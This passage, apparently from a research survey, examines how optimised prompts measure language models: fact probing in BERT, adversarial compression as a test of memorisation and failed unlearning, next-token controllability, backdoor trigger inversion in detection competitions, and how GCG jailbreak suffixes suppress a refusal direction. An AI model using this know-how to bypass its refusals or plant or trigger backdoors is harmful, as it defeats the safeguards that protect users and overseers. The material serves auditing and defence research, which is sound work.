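Sampling many replies distinguishes the original prompt from a rival only if their reply distributions differ enough. With $n$ replies, the log probability of the whole sample is higher under the original prompt than under the rival by $n\times\mathrm{KL}$ on average. The star-formation string has a divergence of 4.4, so for 100 replies the difference is 440. That is easily enough to reject the string, but GCG never found the original prompt to compare it with. For a rival with a divergence of 0.01, the difference would be 1, and the sample would be only 2.7 times as probable under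 the original prompt.

*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports such near ties in an exhaustive test on models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, where it is possible to score every prompt up to a given length. Many prompts had divergences close to that of the best one, and their number grew with the length limit. With a limit of five symbols, the prompt that best fitted the sampled data was usually the correct one, but with longer limits it was often wrong.

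A better optimiser would therefore find closer matches, but not necessarily the original prompt. A fluency penalty can favour text that a person might have written, but it adds an assumption about the author that can't be confirmed from the replies.

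## Measuring what a model knows, has memorised or can be steered to say

Researchers also use prompt searches to measure a model. If a search finds a short prompt that makes the model produce a particular output, they may conclude that the model knows a fact, has memorised a passage, or is easy to steer. Any of these conclusions could be wrong, because the search uses that output as its target and the prompt it finds may contain information about it. The success could then come from the prompt instead of the model.

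### Probing BERT for facts

The LAMA benchmark tests whether a model knows a fact by having it fill in a blank, as in "Dante was born in ____". It covers up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, native language and employer. Shin and colleagues used it to test AutoPrompt on BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. The score is the percentage of facts for which BERT gives the correct word the highest probability. With one hand-written sentence per relation, BERT scores 31.1%.

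A low score may only mean that the prompt is badly worded. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that a model might fail on "Obama is a ____ by profession" but complete "Obama worked as a ____" correctly. They therefore treat the score from any one prompt as a lower bound on what the model knows. They raised BERT's score to 39.6% by mining prompts from text, paraphrasing them and combining several for each relation.

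Shin and colleagues chose the wording by search. For each relation, they collected up to 1,000 facts that were not in the benchmark and searched for five or seven tokens to put between the subject and the blank. They used the same tokens for every subject, so the tokens had to make the right answer probable across many facts. The score rose to 43.3% with seven tokens. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

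When also given a sentence that stated each fact, BERT answered 90.7% correctly. The answers in the sentences were then replaced with false ones, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. Even with a new search for prompts, BERT gave the answer in the sentence only 56.4% of the time, while an older model trained to extract relations from text stayed at about 58%. This suggests that many of BERT's original answers came from what it had learned in training, not from the sentence.

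### Whether the search learns the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked how much of AutoPrompt's gain came from BERT and how much from the facts used in the search. None of those facts appear in the test, but the two sets share their most common answers. In the test, Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and French to 60% of those about native languages.

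A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 17.3% without using a language model. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. It learns, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of shortcut by banning proper nouns, and any word that was an answer in the search data, from the optimised string. But for the relation "position held", AutoPrompt still found the string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", with which BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. The string doesn't contain "bishop", but the word "consecrated" leads BERT to that answer.

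The resulting score can be very misleading, as it is for athletes' positions. The hand-written prompt, "plays in ____ position", scores 0.5%, and AutoPrompt's string scores 41.7%. But a program that always answered "midfielder" would also score 41.7%, and AutoPrompt's string makes BERT give that answer more than 95% of the time, so the higher score is not good evidence of hidden knowledge.

To separate the two sources of correct answers, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and repeated the search. An untrained network contains no learned facts, so any correct answers must come from the examples. AutoPrompt scored 0%. OptiPrompt, their method, scored about 20%, almost entirely by producing the most common answer. OptiPrompt optimises the embeddings directly and never converts them into tokens, which gives it far more freedom than AutoPrompt.

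Some of AutoPrompt's score on the trained BERT may still come from guessing, even though it scored zero on the untrained network. An untrained network is hard to steer, so the search may fail to exploit a pattern there that it could easily exploit in a trained one. When Zhong and colleagues randomised only the embeddings, AutoPrompt scored 57.5% on continents but averaged only about 4% over all the relations.

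Their second control avoids this problem by splitting the test facts into "easy" and "hard". A fact is easy if either the simple classifier or a randomised BERT trained on the examples predicts it correctly, and hard otherwise. AutoPrompt's scores come from its five-token strings.

| Prompt | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Mined or paraphrased, one per relation | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
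| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt improves on the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. Most of its apparent gain in knowledge therefore comes from facts that a program could guess from the examples. The division is approximate, because BERT may also know some of the easy facts, and subtler patterns might make some of the hard ones guessable. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence of extra recall, even though it also learns more from the examples.

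An optimised prompt can also hide what a model knows. AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's prompts made BERT place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, while one of the mined prompts gave the correct answer, Europe. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many prompts and found that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals.

Producing a fact in response to one prompt is also less than people usually mean by knowing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in at least one context, and "known" only if the model answers correctly however someone phrases the question, including when the question runs in the opposite direction. By these definitions, a prompt found by optimisation can show at most that a fact is encoded, and only after controls have ruled out guessing.

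### Memorisation as compression

A similar problem arises in deciding whether a model has memorised a passage. If any prompt is acceptable, a request to repeat the passage would count as proof. If the prompt has to be the passage's own opening words, a developer can defeat the test by instructing the model not to quote. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, allow any prompt but take its length into account. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) for a model $M$ and a passage $y$ is

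$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{\star}|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $x^{\star}$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model write the passage exactly. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so chance plays no part. If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token quotation, the ratio is 4. Schwarzschild and colleagues mainly count a passage as memorised if its ratio is above 1. A prompt that contains the whole passage can't pass, because it is at least as long as the passage.

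Nobody can test every prompt, so they use GCG to search at one length after another:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 steps.
2. If it finds a prompt that works, try again with one token fewer.
3. If it fails, try again with five tokens more and a larger number of steps.
4. Stop on reaching a length that has already failed, or one at least as long as a prompt that works.

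Suppose GCG fails to find a 5-token prompt that produces the 20-token quotation, succeeds with 10, 9 and 8 tokens, and then fails with 7. The next length would be 12, which is longer than the 8-token prompt it has already found, so the search stops and reports a ratio of 20/8 = 2.5. If a working 5-token prompt exists and GCG missed it, the true ratio is at least 4. The search never returns to a length that has failed, so it can't correct this mistake.

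An incomplete search can therefore only understate the ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the search found a shorter prompt that works, but a low ratio may only mean that GCG failed to find one. The search takes from a few minutes to about ten hours per passage, using one GPU for the smaller models and four for those with 7 billion parameters or more.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on several kinds of text, mostly with the open Pythia models, whose training data is public. On Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, and their average ratio was 1.17. None of the 100 random token sequences had a ratio above 1, nor did any sentences from news articles published after the model's training. Wikipedia sentences fell between the quotations and the news. The Wikipedia sentences with ratios above 1 tended to follow a common formula, such as "[name] is a historic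 apartment building in Indianapolis". Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations.

When ChatGPT reworded the 100 quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which Schwarzschild and colleagues take as evidence that the test detects exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1. Some of these may have kept long stretches of the original, or may themselves be in the training data. If neither explains these ratios, a model that has memorised a sentence can sometimes compress a similar one it has never seen.

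A model can also reach a high ratio without memorising the output. For example, it can respond to the short prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" with a very long output by following a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with the copying of creative works.

### Text that a model has supposedly forgotten

The ratio is most useful when a developer claims to have removed something from a model. The simplest method is to instruct the model not to produce it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama-2-7B-Chat to abstain from giving famous quotes, it refused to provide one, but adding a few optimised tokens after the user's request still produced the quotation. This is unsurprising because an instruction doesn't change the weights. All five quotations they tested had ratios above 1 with and without the instruction. These ratios aren't comparable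 with those for Pythia because the search added tokens to a fixed request for a famous quote, and only the added tokens were counted.

A stronger test used methods that change the model's weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to make 5% of the answers less probable. After 16 steps of this "unlearning", the model no longer gave any of those answers exactly in ordinary use. But a considerable share still had a ratio above 1, so an optimised prompt could still recover them.

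We can't attribute all the remaining compression to memory without also measuring the ratios on a copy of Phi-1.5 that was not trained on text about these authors. The answers are formulaic, which may explain some of the compression, and the tests on random text and news sentences don't rule this out because they used a different model and different kinds of text.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much Harry Potter text was compressible as before that training. The model also answered questions about the books when asked in Russian, and it still assigned higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. These last two checks don't use a search, so they are separate evidence that much of the information was still in the weights.

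### Which next tokens a prompt can force

The third measurement concerns control. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) ask in *What's the Magic Word?* which tokens a short added prompt can make a model produce. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and the target is "piano". The target is reachable with $k$ tokens if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens, placed before the text, makes "piano" the most probable next token.

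Let $x_0$ be the existing text, $y$ the target, and $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ the set of all tokens reachable with $k$ tokens. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if

$$\Pr\{y\notin\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\}\le\epsilon$$

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can make the model produce at least 97% of the targets, the model is controllable on that collection with $k=10$ and $\epsilon=0.03$.

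Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to three tokens by trying every token in the vocabulary in front of the text, keeping the best, and repeating this for the position before it. They used GCG for prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens. The texts were Wikipedia passages, 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test. The table gives the percentage of targets they reached with prompts of at most ten tokens.

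| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really comes next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A random token | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Bhargava and colleagues found that a token's original probability was a poor guide to how long a prompt was needed to make it the most probable token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough for some of the least probable tokens. Among the random targets they reached, tokens that originally ranked low needed prompts of about the same length as those that ranked high.

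Finding a prompt proves that a target is reachable, but GCG can miss prompts that exist, so the errors go in one direction, as with the compression ratio. GCG ran for only 34 steps at each prompt length, with 768 candidates per step, so a longer search might reach more of the random tokens.

Proving that an output is out of reach takes a mathematical argument. Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Each output vector of this layer is the sum of a contribution from the prompt and a contribution from the existing text. If the text pushes the output too far from the wanted vector, the prompt can't cancel the error. For position $i$, this is certain if

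$$\lVert Y_{\perp}^{\,i}\rVert>k\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the error, which is the part of the layer's output perpendicular to the wanted vector when the text has no prompt. The right side is an upper limit on the error that $k$ prompt tokens can cancel, with $\gamma_i$ computed from the layer's weights and the sizes of the input vectors. The limit grows with $k$, so fewer outputs are provably unreachable with longer prompts. The result covers only one layer, so it doesn't establish which tokens a complete model can produce.

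### How much of the answer fits in the prompt

Counting bits makes the common objection precise. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits. A prompt of ten tokens can therefore carry about 150 bits, ten times as much as it takes to specify one next token. There are about $10^{45}$ such prompts and only 32,000 possible targets, so it would be surprising if most targets had no prompt that worked. The same count gives very different results for the three measurements:

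| Measurement | Optimised string | Most it can carry | Needed to specify the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact probe | 5 tokens for 1,000 facts | 75 bits | 15,000 bits |
| Compression ratio of 4 | 5 tokens for a 20-token passage | 75 bits | 300 bits |
| Next-token control | 10 tokens for one token | 150 bits | 15 bits |

The objection is therefore most serious for next-token control. A 97% success rate on the true next token doesn't show that the model knew how the text continued, because the prompt had ample room to specify the answer. If only the prompt mattered, random target tokens would be as easy to reach as the true ones, but their success rate on Falcon-7B was less than half as high. The model's own predictions evidently help, although even this lower rate shows that a prompt can often force a token unrelated to the text. That isn't a problem if the aim is to measure how far prompts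 can control the model's output.

In the fact probe, 75 bits are too few to encode 1,000 separate answers but easily enough to encode one, which gives a high score when 72% of the questions have the same answer. The last column overstates how much information the answers require because it assumes that every token is equally likely. Using the same string for many unseen facts therefore prevents the string from storing a list of answers, but the string could still supply a good guess, so the probe also needs the untrained model and the division into easy and hard facts.

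The same correction weakens the compression ratio as evidence of memorisation. Thompson and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token for ordinary passages, or about 5.3 bits. Twenty tokens of ordinary text therefore need only about 107 bits, and eight optimised tokens can carry 120 bits. In principle, a sentence the model has never seen could have a ratio of 2.5, if the model mapped prompts to outputs as efficiently as an ideal code.

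GCG came nowhere near this limit on the news sentences, since it never found a prompt shorter than the sentence itself. A threshold of 1 works partly because the search is inefficient. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that some little-used optimisers beat the current defaults on tasks other than measuring memorisation. A better optimiser should find shorter prompts for memorised quotations, but it might also push ordinary sentences above 1, so anyone who changes the optimiser should repeat the tests on random and unseen text. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with random search and got slightly longer prompts but the same pattern across the four kinds of text.

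The paper also considers a stricter threshold, which requires the model to compress a passage more than SMAZ, a general program for compressing short English texts. Far fewer passages then count as memorised. This threshold allows for some of the regularities of English, but SMAZ captures far fewer of them than a large model does, so the correction is only partial.

Another control is to keep the answer out of the search. In the Harry Potter experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues also optimised prompts to make the model reply affirmatively, without using the correct answers. These prompts elicited 57% of the correct responses from the original Llama-2 and 50% after the unlearning. The search could not have written the answers into these prompts, so the result is better evidence of stored information than one from a prompt optimised for the exact text.

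The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. Schwarzschild and colleagues could not test the leading models of their time because they had neither the weights nor the training data. The definitions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* depend only on a model's answers, so researchers can apply them to closed models too. With open models, the prompt may still supply the answer. In *Claudini*, for example, GPT-5.5's shortcut was a 15-token string that contained the ten-token target. Its compression ratio would have been 0.67, well below the threshold for memorisation.

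## Searching for hidden behaviours and backdoor triggers

An auditor can write an unwanted behaviour as an objective and search for inputs that cause it, before users find them by chance. The behaviour may be an accident, such as a shortcut learned from flawed training data, or a backdoor that someone planted. Tests with ordinary prompts can miss both, because the inputs that cause them may be rare or unlike anything a tester would think to try.

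### Shortcuts learned from training data

The word "nobody" ruined three models' ability to recognise that one sentence follows from another, so Wallace and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than chance would predict. For example, if a third of all sentence pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs containing "nobody" are, the word appears in contradictions 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. In the real dataset, "nobody" had the highest score of any word.

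They then tested high-scoring words taken straight from the ranking, without any search. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding "no" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89% to 2.3%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.5%. A simple word count could predict which words would work, so the models had almost certainly learned the fault from the data.

The searches found no added word that reliably made the models say that the second sentence followed from the first. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed word can't increase the overlap in every pair.

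Word counts explained much less in a second task, where a model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. A short string containing "new york", surrounded by words such as "where", made the model answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". Replacing "new york" in the string with "los angeles" raised the figure to 49.2%, so the effect came mostly from the surrounding words. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to the word "where", "when" or "who", their strings worked every time. The model evidently chose text that suited the type of question, often largely ignoring the rest of the question.

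### Searching for the prompt and the output together

An auditor often knows what kind of output to look for but not its exact words. For example, a model that answers a French prompt in English is unhelpful whatever it writes. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ at the same time. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), maximises

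$$\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x)$$

The first term, the auditing objective, measures how well the pair matches the unwanted behaviour. In the French example, it adds up how French each prompt token is and how English each output token is. The second term rewards outputs the model is likely to write after the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $p(o\mid x)$ exceeds 0.5, each output token must have a probability above 0.5, so a model that always picks the most probable token will write $o$. In practice, much lower probabilities are often enough.

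Ordinary gradient ranking works badly on the output tokens. Replacing one of them changes how probable the later tokens are, and also how probable the new token itself is after the earlier text. The gradient at that position contains only the first effect, and at the last output token it contains nothing from the model's probability at all. ARCA handles the two effects separately when it updates a position:

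1. Run the model once to get the exact probability of every possible token at that position.
2. Estimate the effect on the rest of the objective by averaging the gradients at several random tokens.
3. Add the two, and compute the true objective for the $k$ tokens with the best totals.
4. Keep the best token and move to the next position.

Prompt tokens don't need the first step, but the averaging in the second step still helps with them, because a gradient taken only at the current token is less reliable for distant tokens.

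Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). When they fixed the output to the name of a US senator, ARCA found a working prompt for GPT-2 in 72% of runs, AutoPrompt in 58% and GBDA in no more than 5%. The gap between ARCA and AutoPrompt was much larger when the search could also change the output. On the language-switching task and on a search for harmless prompts with offensive completions, ARCA regularly found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

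Some of the prompts exposed errors that users could easily run into. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had already left that office. Others were less natural, such as "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". That prompt is mostly French words but isn't a French sentence, so the output is weak evidence of how the model treats French speakers. Jones and colleagues added a fluency term and held the opening words fixed to get more natural prompts.

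An auditing search can exploit flaws in its objective. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score offensiveness, ARCA found text that the network scored as offensive but that wasn't. They switched to a simpler score that rates each token separately. This score is harder to exploit, but it will miss an insult made entirely of innocent words.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is harder to find because an attacker has chosen both the behaviour and the phrase that triggers it. The attacker plants it by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to behave normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. Trigger inversion is the search for a string that activates the hidden behaviour.

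TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, tested the method at length. In its April 2024 language-model round, inversion methods from two teams, at Purdue and SRI, separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. But the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same behaviour, or when the trigger resembles ordinary text.

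Ranking models by how suspicious they look is also easier than reconstructing a trigger, which was the task in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. They had the models' weights but could not change them, and a method could use no more than two days on an A100 GPU.

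The challenge had two scores. The first, called REASR, measures how closely the model's output after a submitted string matches the target text. The second, recall, measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target and $X$ the set of submitted strings, then

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

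BLEU is a measure of overlap between two texts that counts shared words and short sequences of words. The formula finds the closest submission to each planted trigger and averages the results. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* gives these scores:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Wallace and colleagues' method | 0.131 | 0.030 |
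| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model write almost any target but barely recovered the triggers. Sentences drawn at random from text resembling the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because some words match by accident. Most participants also reached a REASR close to 100%, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could find strings that forced the targets. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits these results and doubts that existing inversion methods are fit for reliable audits. It also suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, but this is a conjecture.

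The difference between the two GCG rows shows how much the implementation can matter. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who also designed EPO, won one of the competition's tracks. Their *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* reports that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the triggers and targets had nothing visible in common. The team therefore kept pools of starting strings, filled them with the example triggers, and added each new string that worked. It is unclear why known triggers make good starting points, but the planting process may have left the triggers in a connected region of the search space. That would help an auditor only if they already knew one trigger.

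A later competition, on models that write computer code, used the same two scores. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which uses the competition as a research task for AI agents, participants received a model with five known triggers for practice and then had to recover tens of unknown ones, each at most ten tokens long.

### Finding triggers by comparing models

Recovery went better in a competition whose participants could compare several poisoned models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama-2-7B trained to refuse harmful requests, each with a different backdoor trigger. Adding the trigger to any request switched the refusals off. Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. A separate reward model then rated the safety of the replies and gave lower scores to more harmful ones.

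| String added to the requests | Fourth model | Sum over five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −5.2 | −37.7 |
| First-placed team (TML) | −7.1 | −33.4 |
| Second-placed team (Krystof Mitka) | −5.2 | −29.7 |
| Third-placed team (Cod) | −4.9 | −20.4 |

The two leading teams began with the embedding matrices instead of the models' replies. All five models came from the same base model, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens. A token whose embedding in one model is far from its embedding in the other four may therefore belong to a trigger. For four of the models, TML reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. This made random search practical, because 62 tokens form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with about 3×10²² for the full vocabulary.

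Mitka recovered the fourth model's trigger, a phrase about apple juice, exactly. For the fifth model, the embeddings revealed only parts of a climate slogan. Mitka guessed the rest, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and omitted only the final exclamation mark.

The embeddings were less useful to TML on the fourth model. Without a trigger, that model often refused in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to search for a string that made the usual refusal less probable. The string it found produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. A team that saw only the score could reasonably have thought it had found the backdoor. Rando and colleagues call TML's string the only submission to beat a planted trigger, although their leaderboard shows that another team's string also did so on the same model, with a score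 of −6.0.

On the first model, by contrast, the planted trigger scored −12.0 and the best submission scored only −7.0. An auditor can't assume that the strongest string a search finds is as strong as the planted one.

The competition's conditions favoured the searchers. A real auditor will rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors, and a quarter of the training data was poisoned. Rando and colleagues note that 5% is enough for the attack to succeed, and they leave open whether the embedding comparison would still work at that level.

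### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

Participants in the 2023 challenge knew the target texts, but an auditor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite it as a defence that came from research on text optimisation.

Searching for the output is easier than searching for the trigger because a language model writes from left to right. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "The museum is closed on all public holidays" whenever the trigger appears. The trigger is needed mainly to produce the first few words. After those, the model may complete the sentence without the trigger, since it has seen the same sequence many times. A scanner can therefore start a reply with each token in the vocabulary, after a range of ordinary prompts,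 and look for a continuation that the model gives with high probability whatever the prompt. With a typical vocabulary, that means trying 32,000 first tokens, compared with about 10⁴⁵ possible triggers of ten tokens.

This approach works only if the planted output is a fixed text. The backdoors that Rando and colleagues studied have no such text, because they make the model comply with whatever the user asks. A clean model can also complete stock text, such as a standard refusal or a software licence, from its first few words. A scanner has to separate stock text from planted text, and someone still has to judge whether the recovered text is harmful.

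### Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

A string that produces the behaviour is weak evidence of a backdoor, because GCG can also make models that nobody has tampered with produce chosen text, as it did for most of the exact-text targets on Vicuna-7B. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a search finds a working string for 99% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones. A successful search then raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 1.1%.

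A failed search doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviours. When Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions, ARCA missed almost nine in ten of them. Backdoors can be even harder to find because, as Graham and colleagues found, a partly correct password may score no better than a wrong one. Cryptographers have also described ways to plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* notes that published demonstrations of these cover only toy models. Proving that a model lacks a given failure is an unsolved problem, according to Jones and colleagues.

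Straznickas and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how closely training has tied a behaviour to its exact trigger phrase. The first is to start the search at the trigger and record how much small changes improve the objective. If the tie is close, they should improve it little. The second is to start from random strings and record how often, and how quickly, the search finds text that produces the behaviour.

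The planted triggers in the challenge did poorly on the first measurement. In the practice models, the optimiser easily found better strings close to them. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models. Better strings took longer to find there, but the triggers were still not consistently the best strings nearby. This helps explain the low recall, because a search that follows the objective will move away from such a trigger even if it starts there.

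Neither measurement can identify a planted trigger by itself. GCG tends to stop at local minima, so an accidental string will often score at least as well as a planted one on the first measurement. The second measurement needs a baseline, because 100 GPU-hours without success means little unless we know how long the same search takes on a clean model.

The best baseline is the model from before the suspect training. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* suggests designing objectives that use differences between the two models' behaviour, or that use the suspect model's activations when it processes a possible trigger and its target. A string that works only on the later model is more suspicious than one that works equally well on both, which is probably accidental. But ordinary training also changes which accidental strings work, so a copy of the earlier model trained on clean data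 would be a better control. Outside a competition, the auditor may have neither the earlier model nor such a copy.

Anyone can test random strings as a control. Without this control, an auditor could mistake a general weakness for a trigger. In Rando and colleagues' preliminary tests, five random strings lowered the first model's average safety score from 2.8 to −0.5 and the fourth model's from 3.3 to 0.8, but barely changed the second model's.

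The purpose of the audit determines whether the distinction matters. Someone investigating who tampered with a model needs the planted phrase, but a developer deciding whether to release the model has reason to worry about any string that causes the behaviour, particularly a short or natural one.

### Models trained to write the prompts

Researchers can also train a second language model to write such inputs. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li et al., 2025) calls these models investigator agents. Most training methods use reinforcement learning, in which the investigator writes a prompt, receives a score for the target model's reply, and becomes more likely to write prompts that score well. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the most successful method in an early version by Perez and colleagues (2022) elicited offensive replies about 40%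 of the time.

Investigators write clearly more readable prompts than GCG. They start as ordinary language models, so their prompts tend to look like something a person might type, whereas GCG needs a fluency penalty to produce prompts that even partly resemble human writing.

Which method needs less compute depends on the number of behaviours to test. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that investigators take a lot of compute to train but can then write prompts for many inputs, while a discrete search needs no training but starts afresh each time. If an investigator took 1,000 GPU-hours to train and almost none to use, and each search took one GPU-hour, the investigator would need less compute overall after 1,000 searches. For a single suspicious behaviour, or a model that changes every week, the search would usually be the better choice.

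The two methods also suit different behaviours. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so an investigator can look for behaviours such as flattery, which a judge can recognise but which has no fixed wording and no gradient. Discrete search suits exact outputs and strange inputs better. One of the triggers in Rando and colleagues' competition was a jumble of digits and punctuation, which a model that writes natural English would hardly ever propose. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that ARCA uses less computation than Perez's method and can find rarer behaviours, because it optimises the objective more directly. A long password is hard for both methods to find, because a half-correct guess may score no better than a wrong one.

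## What optimised suffixes do inside the model

A jailbreak suffix found by GCG turns a refusal into compliance without changing the request. Researchers can compare a model's activations with and without the suffix to study what refusal depends on inside the model.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

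$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at every layer and at each of the final template tokens, the fixed tokens between a user's message and the model's reply. They then tested each candidate on further instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little effect on other behaviour.

Suppose that activations have only two entries, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (3, 4). Adding it to the harmless average gives the harmful average. To erase the direction from an activation $x$, a program subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along it:

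$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, which is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the activation (4, 5) with $\hat r$ is 6.4, and subtracting $6.4\,\hat r$ from the activation leaves (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the refusal direction at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous". The name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect, and Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

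They then studied one suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions without a suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activation along the refusal direction was high without a suffix and stayed high with a random one. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

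To find the cause, Arditi and colleagues looked at attention, the operation that carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix information from those tokens. The weights sum to one. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put much of their weight on the request, but with the optimised suffix present, that weight shifted to the suffix. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a similar change on four models and 100 harmful requests. Attention to the request fell significantly between the start and end of a GCG run.

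### Tracing the suffix's influence

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) combined 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix's universality is the share of requests it works on.

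To find the path by which a suffix takes effect, they first took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time, in every layer. Blocking the path to the final template tokens almost always restored the refusal, while blocking the direct path to the reply's opening words did so only occasionally.

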